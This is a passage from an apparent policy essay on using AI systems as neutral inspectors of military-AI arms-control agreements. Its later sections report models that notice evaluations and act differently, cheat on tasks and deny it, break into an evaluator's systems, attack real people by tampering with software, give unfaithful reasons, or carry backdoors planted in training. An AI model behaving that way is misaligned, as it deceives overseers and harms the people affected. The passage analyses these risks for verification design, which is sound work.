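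Cankaya aims for equipment that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network taps in more detail but expressly does not address which uses of AI to allow or whether a declared use complies with the rules.

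### What 300 clean checks would prove

If a fraction *p* of the cases had no officer's decision, the chance that *n* random checks would all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% for 300 checks gives

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

After 300 checks without a fault, the intermediary could therefore report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases broke the rule. The size of the log makes almost no difference to this percentage, which is why Cankaya considers random checks affordable even for very large data centres. It makes a big difference to the number of breaches that could remain:

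| Checks in a day, all clean | Highest breach rate at 95% confidence | Breaches in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

The result for 300 checks is consistent with nearly 10,000 breaches a day. A state that let software decide 1,000 cases a day would pass the 300 checks about three days out of four.

Thirty days of clean results amount to 9,000 checks, which lower the limit to about 330 breaches a day if the state behaves the same way throughout. But a state could keep to the rule for years and then hand its most important decisions to software on the first day of a war. If software decided 50 cases that day, 300 random checks would have only a 1.5% chance of finding one.

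The intermediary would find breaches far more often if it concentrated on the cases that matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the million cases ended with someone firing a weapon, and the 50 breaches were among them. If the intermediary took its 300 checks from those 2,000 cases, it would find at least one breach more than 99.9% of the time. The list of contents in Cankaya's design would make this selection possible. But if the list showed which cases ended in firing, the rival would also learn how often the state had fired, so the intermediary should select those cases inside the sealed room.

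Even a perfect set of signatures would not show that the officers had thought about the cases. Suppose 200 officers signed all million decisions in eight-hour shifts. They would have 200 × 8 × 3,600 = 5.76 million seconds between them, or less than six seconds per case. Giving each case a full minute would take almost 2,100 officers. The intermediary could report the average time available per case even if every record looked correct, though a higher average would not prove that the officers used the time. During exercises, the states could also insert deliberate mistakes into the software's proposals, such as an airliner marked as hostile, and count how many the officers rejected.

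Sampling the log cannot find decisions that were never logged. The network taps would help find unlogged decisions on monitored servers, but not those made on an undeclared computer or on a chip inside a drone. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every hidden group of about eight high-end AI chips. Software that picks out targets may need fewer chips than that.

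### Two organizations, one piece of code

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried out part of such a system with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the institute and the company could run a test together without sharing its contents. A researcher wrote the code for the test using dummy data. Both organizations read and signed the code, and an enclave then ran it on the real files. Open Skies members similarly certified a camera together before anyone flew with it.

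The "real" files were also stand-ins: Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the code. Some of them wanted a simpler sign that the result was sound, like the padlock in a web browser. Military officials would probably want a more detailed one, since a rival could fake a simple sign.

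A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The US government's AI testing centre has also agreed to work with OpenMined on such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

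The 2026 trial was an advance because it used valuable secrets from two organizations while protecting each one's from the other. However, the enclaves ran on Google's cloud service, so the company being tested also supplied the equipment. All the parties wanted the trial to succeed, as the hosts of the nuclear information barriers had. The task was also easier than monitoring an agreement, because the testers only had to measure how a model answered questions, not decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

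These trials fit the mixed assessments published in July 2025. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) described approaches he considered workable and argued that investing early in verification could widen the range of possible agreements. Baker and colleagues were more cautious about how much of the technology was ready. Since then, engineers have shown that confidential tests work between cooperating organizations. No published trial has been run between rival governments or on military records.

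### An inspectorate around the machines

Andersson Sundén and colleagues start with the design of an institution rather than a device. They propose a three-layer organization that would combine automatic challenge inspections, a network modelled on the test-ban organization's to monitor computer activity, and inspectors organized like those of the chemical weapons body. The inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and look into anomalies or requests from member states.

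For the two states in the example, the inspectors would be more useful than the network, which would reveal little about who makes the decisions in a command centre. The inspectors could ask officers how they handled cases, compare duty rosters with signatures and look for computers missing from the state's declaration.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, several of which rely on people. Inspectors could work full-time inside an organization, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. At least five employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is taking place. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum for their families. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crimes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

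An officer who knows that software is making the decisions would be a better source than any log the state prepared for inspection. But soldiers who report their own army to a rival risk prison or worse, and a false report could be a provocation. The intermediary would need other evidence before making a finding, as weapons inspectors do when governments give them intelligence.

The inspectorate would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. At the engineers' rates, a team of 100 would cost $50–300 million a year instead of $8–13 million. If the inspectorate could not afford this, it might borrow experts from governments or AI companies, as the UN inspectors in Iraq borrowed government staff. The rules would also need frequent revision, because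 AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

### Letting an AI system rule on disputes

Some advocates of AI mediation propose that an AI system settle disputes as well as collect evidence. When two parties signed a contract, the system would explain how it understood the terms so that they could correct any misunderstanding. If a dispute arose, it would gather documents, question each side in private and set out the best case for each before giving a reasoned decision. The losing side could ask for a review and eventually appeal to a human.

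An AI system could serve as the arbitrator that the Open Skies Treaty lacked, but a great power would probably be no more willing to accept a ruling against it from software than from a person. The system might also have to choose between two sets of digital records, either of which could be forged.

An AI arbitrator could be more useful before the parties sign an agreement than after. The two states could ask it to apply their draft to hundreds of invented cases, such as an officer approving 500 targets with a single click. If the states disagreed about whether that counted as 500 decisions, they could rewrite the rule before either stood to gain from a particular answer.

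### Who would decide, and who would be in control

The designs differ most in what happens after the AI system finds something wrong.

| Design | Closest arms control precedent | Who judges a suspected breach |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Information barrier | The model answers yes or no, with no set procedure afterwards |
| Rowstron | Information barrier with a limit on questions | The model answers narrow questions, and the questioning party draws the conclusion |
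| *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* | Information barrier, explanations and return visits | The model, including on appeal |
| Cankaya | National technical means and IAEA sampling | The computers flag a problem, and people investigate under rules not yet written |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Test-ban network and chemical weapons inspectors | People, though it is unclear which ones |
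| AI arbitration | Court or arbitrator | The model, with a possible appeal to people |

Cankaya's division of labour, which leaves the verdict to people, suits two nuclear powers best, because neither would let a machine declare it in breach of a treaty. The parties would still have to choose those people, give them a deadline and decide what happens if they cannot agree.

The proposals cover equipment in more detail than institutional design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred measures. The survey leaves out work that discusses only institutional design, which is reasonable for comparing technical measures. But a government that adopted all of these measures would still have to settle institutional questions, such as who can dismiss the chief inspector.

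The designs contribute most on access. They offer plausible ways to check a secret record without handing it over, which makes it easier for a state to agree to monitoring. They do much less to find records that a state has withheld. An auditor could at least ask for files that seemed to be missing and report how complete its access had been, as test-ban inspectors would.

Several designs leave too much control with the party under inspection. In Rowstron's experiment, that party started the auditor and supplied the account for the commercial model that did the auditor's reasoning. In a treaty, this would be like letting a government choose its own inspectors. Cankaya's separate computers are a better safeguard because no single state could change the result unnoticed. However, either state could block results by making its computer disagree.

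Short, fixed answers would also be easy to misuse. The inspected state could present "no fault found" as proof of compliance, so the answer should include the number of checks and the highest breach rate consistent with the results. The parties would need to agree on whether either could publish the answer without the other's consent.

Politics could also affect the system through the model's instructions. The designs that require both parties to approve those instructions stop either one from quietly widening the search, but they also let either one block a new question. If the two states discovered after a year that their officers were approving cases in batches, the intermediary could not check for this until both states agreed to the change, including the one that benefited from the gap.

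## What changes when the neutral party is an AI model

A seismometer responds to a calibration blast as it would to a secret bomb test, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union could learn so much from measuring each other's announced explosions in 1988. An AI model, however, can recognize a test and may behave differently during it.

### A model that notices the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading AI models, some before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

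The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real inspections. A model that suspected a test every time would have no reason to behave differently during real inspections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model overlooks violations whenever it decides that nobody is testing it. If it recognizes 95% of tests and mistakes 20% of real inspections for tests, it will overlook violations in 5% of tests but 80% of real inspections.

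Anthropic has looked for this effect with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for it, whereas seismologists in the dispute over Soviet tests at least knew that the Nevada formula made explosions in Kazakhstan look too big.

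*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI differs fundamentally from the instruments of earlier arms control. Those instruments made physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside an AI model, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

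### Inspectors that cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table gives average rates over 25 scenarios, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
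|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An AI inspector might cheat by reporting that it had checked 300 records when it had read only 30. Even a model that cheated in only 0.8% of inspections would, at one inspection a day, have a 95% chance of cheating at least once in a year (1 − 0.992³⁶⁵). Gray Swan's tasks differ from treaty inspections, so its figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how an inspector would behave. A low rate is also less reassuring if the model recognized that it was being tested.

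Asking the model whether it cheated may not help. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model, while trying to cheat, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, according to AISI. Inspectors often face tasks they cannot complete, such as checking a file that no longer exists. An AI intermediary would need a way to report that it cannot complete a task, and its developers would have to train it to do so rather than invent an answer.

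A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it acted. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A well-written explanation of a finding would therefore not prove that the intermediary had reached it for the reasons given.

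### Hiding the tests in real records

The best way to address these problems is to give the model very little to do. If it only read officers' notes and chose from a few fixed answers, with ordinary software doing the rest, it could not skip files or run code. This would remove many opportunities to cheat, though the model's answers could still be wrong.

The parties could also make tests harder to recognize by hiding them in real data. A state might alter 100 entries in its own log so that they looked like violations. If the model caught all 100, the parties could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 3% of violations of that kind (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The state would have to deposit a sealed list of the altered entries beforehand, so that it couldn't later claim that a real violation was one of the tests.

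Baker and colleagues considered three ways to run technical checks: fixed tests, human auditors, and AI auditors that design new tests as they go. In 2025 they thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to be auditors. Models have since become much more capable, so reliability is now the bigger concern, which is a reason to start with fixed tests.

### Who trains, hosts and updates the inspector

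The most capable models come from American companies. The best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. The United States and China would therefore probably have to choose between an inspector trained in one of the two countries and a less capable one.

Training gives a supplier the most control. A developer could train a model to overlook records containing a certain phrase, and nobody could reliably detect this behaviour by examining the billions of numbers that make up the model. A company that hosts the model might be able to see the data or switch the service off. An update could change the model's judgement between inspections, and it would give a supplier a chance to tamper with the system, as American technicians did when they hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment.

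The supplier may also decide who can examine the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a treaty could not depend on a company choosing to cooperate.

A country may distrust an AI inspector supplied by its rival. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could easily see an American-trained inspector the same way.

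Open weights would solve part of the problem. Both governments could download the same model, run it on their own computers and agree that neither would update it alone. But they would still have to trust whoever trained it. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst cheaters.

The two governments may do better to train a small model together for this one task, much as American and Russian scientists jointly designed the AVNG plutonium detector. A model that only has to read short notes does not need to be among the world's most capable. Both sides could inspect the training data. If they used the same type of hardware and fixed every random choice in advance, each could also repeat the training and check that it produced the same model.

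But the parties could not keep that model forever. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held up since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. A model trained in 2026 would eventually have to check records forged with much better AI. The parties would need to schedule updates and test each new version together, which would give either side a regular chance to stall.

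### When two models make the same mistake

Each government could instead choose its own model and accept a result only when the two models agreed. This would protect well against sabotage, because a bias hidden in one model would make it disagree with the other. Unintentional errors would be harder to catch, because different models tend to make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. The best American model and the best Chinese one could therefore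 share many of their mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. An intermediary that reads reports written by military software might therefore judge one state's reports more leniently if that state's software came from the same family of models as the intermediary.

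Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given one is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that each model misses 5% of violations. The two middle correlations in the table are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured in one of their tests.

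| Relationship between the models | Correlation of errors | Violations both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 2.5 |
| Different families | 0.26 | 15 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 20 |
| Identical | 1 | 50 |

Using models from different families reduces missed violations by only about a quarter. Two models from the same family that each missed 2.5% of violations would do better, because both would miss only about 9 in 1,000. In the experiments themselves, the choice of family mattered even less. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and another way of reading the models reversed the difference. Adding more models does not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

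Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to check for shared errors without knowing the right answers, which would be useful when nobody is allowed to open the log. The parties ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the officer approved before the order went out" and "the order went out before the officer approved". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared. It cannot detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

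### Why counting chips is not enough

Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that specialized chips could make AI about as easy to check, because training the largest models takes thousands of them. Governments would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing what they compute. They would also need a limited verification system that they could expand later. The strongest nuclear systems grew this way. The IAEA's safeguards, for example, at first covered only research reactors.

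Some of the works Hatz reviewed are more sceptical of the nuclear analogy. One notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that a trained model, once released, can spread in a way that has no close nuclear parallel. Others stress that software is intangible, that private companies lead its development and that governments disagree about the dangers. Hatz still finds the analogy useful, partly because it can show which methods will not work for AI.

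Baker's argument is persuasive for large-scale training, but it does not extend to delegation agreements. Two command centres could each run the same model on a hundred identical chips, with one showing the model's recommendation to an officer and the other sending it straight to a missile launcher. The difference could be a single line in a settings file, and an inspector who counted the chips or measured their power use would not detect it.

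Decisions are also hard to count. Suppose software examines 1,000 possible targets, discards 990 and shows the other 10 to an officer, who approves eight. The log contains eight human approvals, but the software alone ruled out 990 targets. The parties would have to agree on whether that counts as delegation.

AI's many uses make the inspector's job harder still. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to check whether a system is present and also judge what it can do and what it is for.

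One answer is to make the forbidden arrangement physically different from the permitted one. Hatz describes a study of the INF Treaty that recommends this for AI systems, and the SALT II negotiators did something similar when the Soviet Union agreed to alter its tanker aircraft. A delegation agreement could require every launch order to pass through a switch that only a person can operate. Inspectors could then examine the wiring without reading any software. This might work for a few hundred nuclear missiles, but it is unlikely to work for thousands of cheap drones. It also wouldn't stop an officer from throwing the switch every time the software recommended a launch.

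### What an AI could do better than an inspector

With an AI intermediary, an agreement would need fewer experts, who are hard to hire and keep. Senior AI engineers may earn about 4 to 38 times as much as international inspectors, based on figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The chemical weapons organization loses experienced staff because it limits their employment to seven years, a period in which AI would go through three to fourteen of its cycles of change. Extra copies of a model cost far less than extra inspectors, but the parties would still need a few people who understood the model well enough to test it, and AI companies pay such people the most.

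An AI can also read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. A person spending ten minutes on each of those would have needed about 770 working years.

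If a state logs a million decisions a day, reading the whole log would catch far more violations than sampling it. If 50 of those decisions were violations, a few hundred random checks would almost certainly miss them all, while a model that read every decision and caught 99% of violations would probably find at least 49. But if the model also wrongly flagged one proper decision in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so the parties would need a second, more careful check of the decisions it flagged.

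Even if a model reads every record it is given, the records may be incomplete. An earlier Anthropic search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. The company discovered that set while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in in it.

Another advantage is that an AI model can be made to forget what it has seen. A human inspector who has walked through a command centre will remember the layout, and a government that fears an air strike has reason to worry about that. Reading a file does not change a model's weights, so the parties could erase what it had learned by wiping its working memory and temporary files. But an erased model would start afresh at each inspection, whereas IAEA inspectors get to know a plant over years of visits and notice when something has changed. The parties also could not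 question the erased model about a disputed finding, so the inspected state would have to keep the original records, with digital fingerprints to reveal any changes, for a new copy of the model to examine again.

Finally, both sides can have identical copies of a model, which lets them check it in ways no government can check a human inspector. Each could try its copy on thousands of examples before signing the agreement, and rerun the model on a disputed record to check the result.

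A cheating state could also use its copy of the model to practise fooling it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. If one forged log in 10,000 fooled the model, a state that tried 100,000 would find about ten that worked. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then neither side could examine it properly. The parties could instead approve ten models in advance and draw one by lot for each inspection, as designers of information barriers have proposed for hardware. A forger would then need a log that fooled most of the ten, which may be easier than it sounds if the models make the same mistakes.
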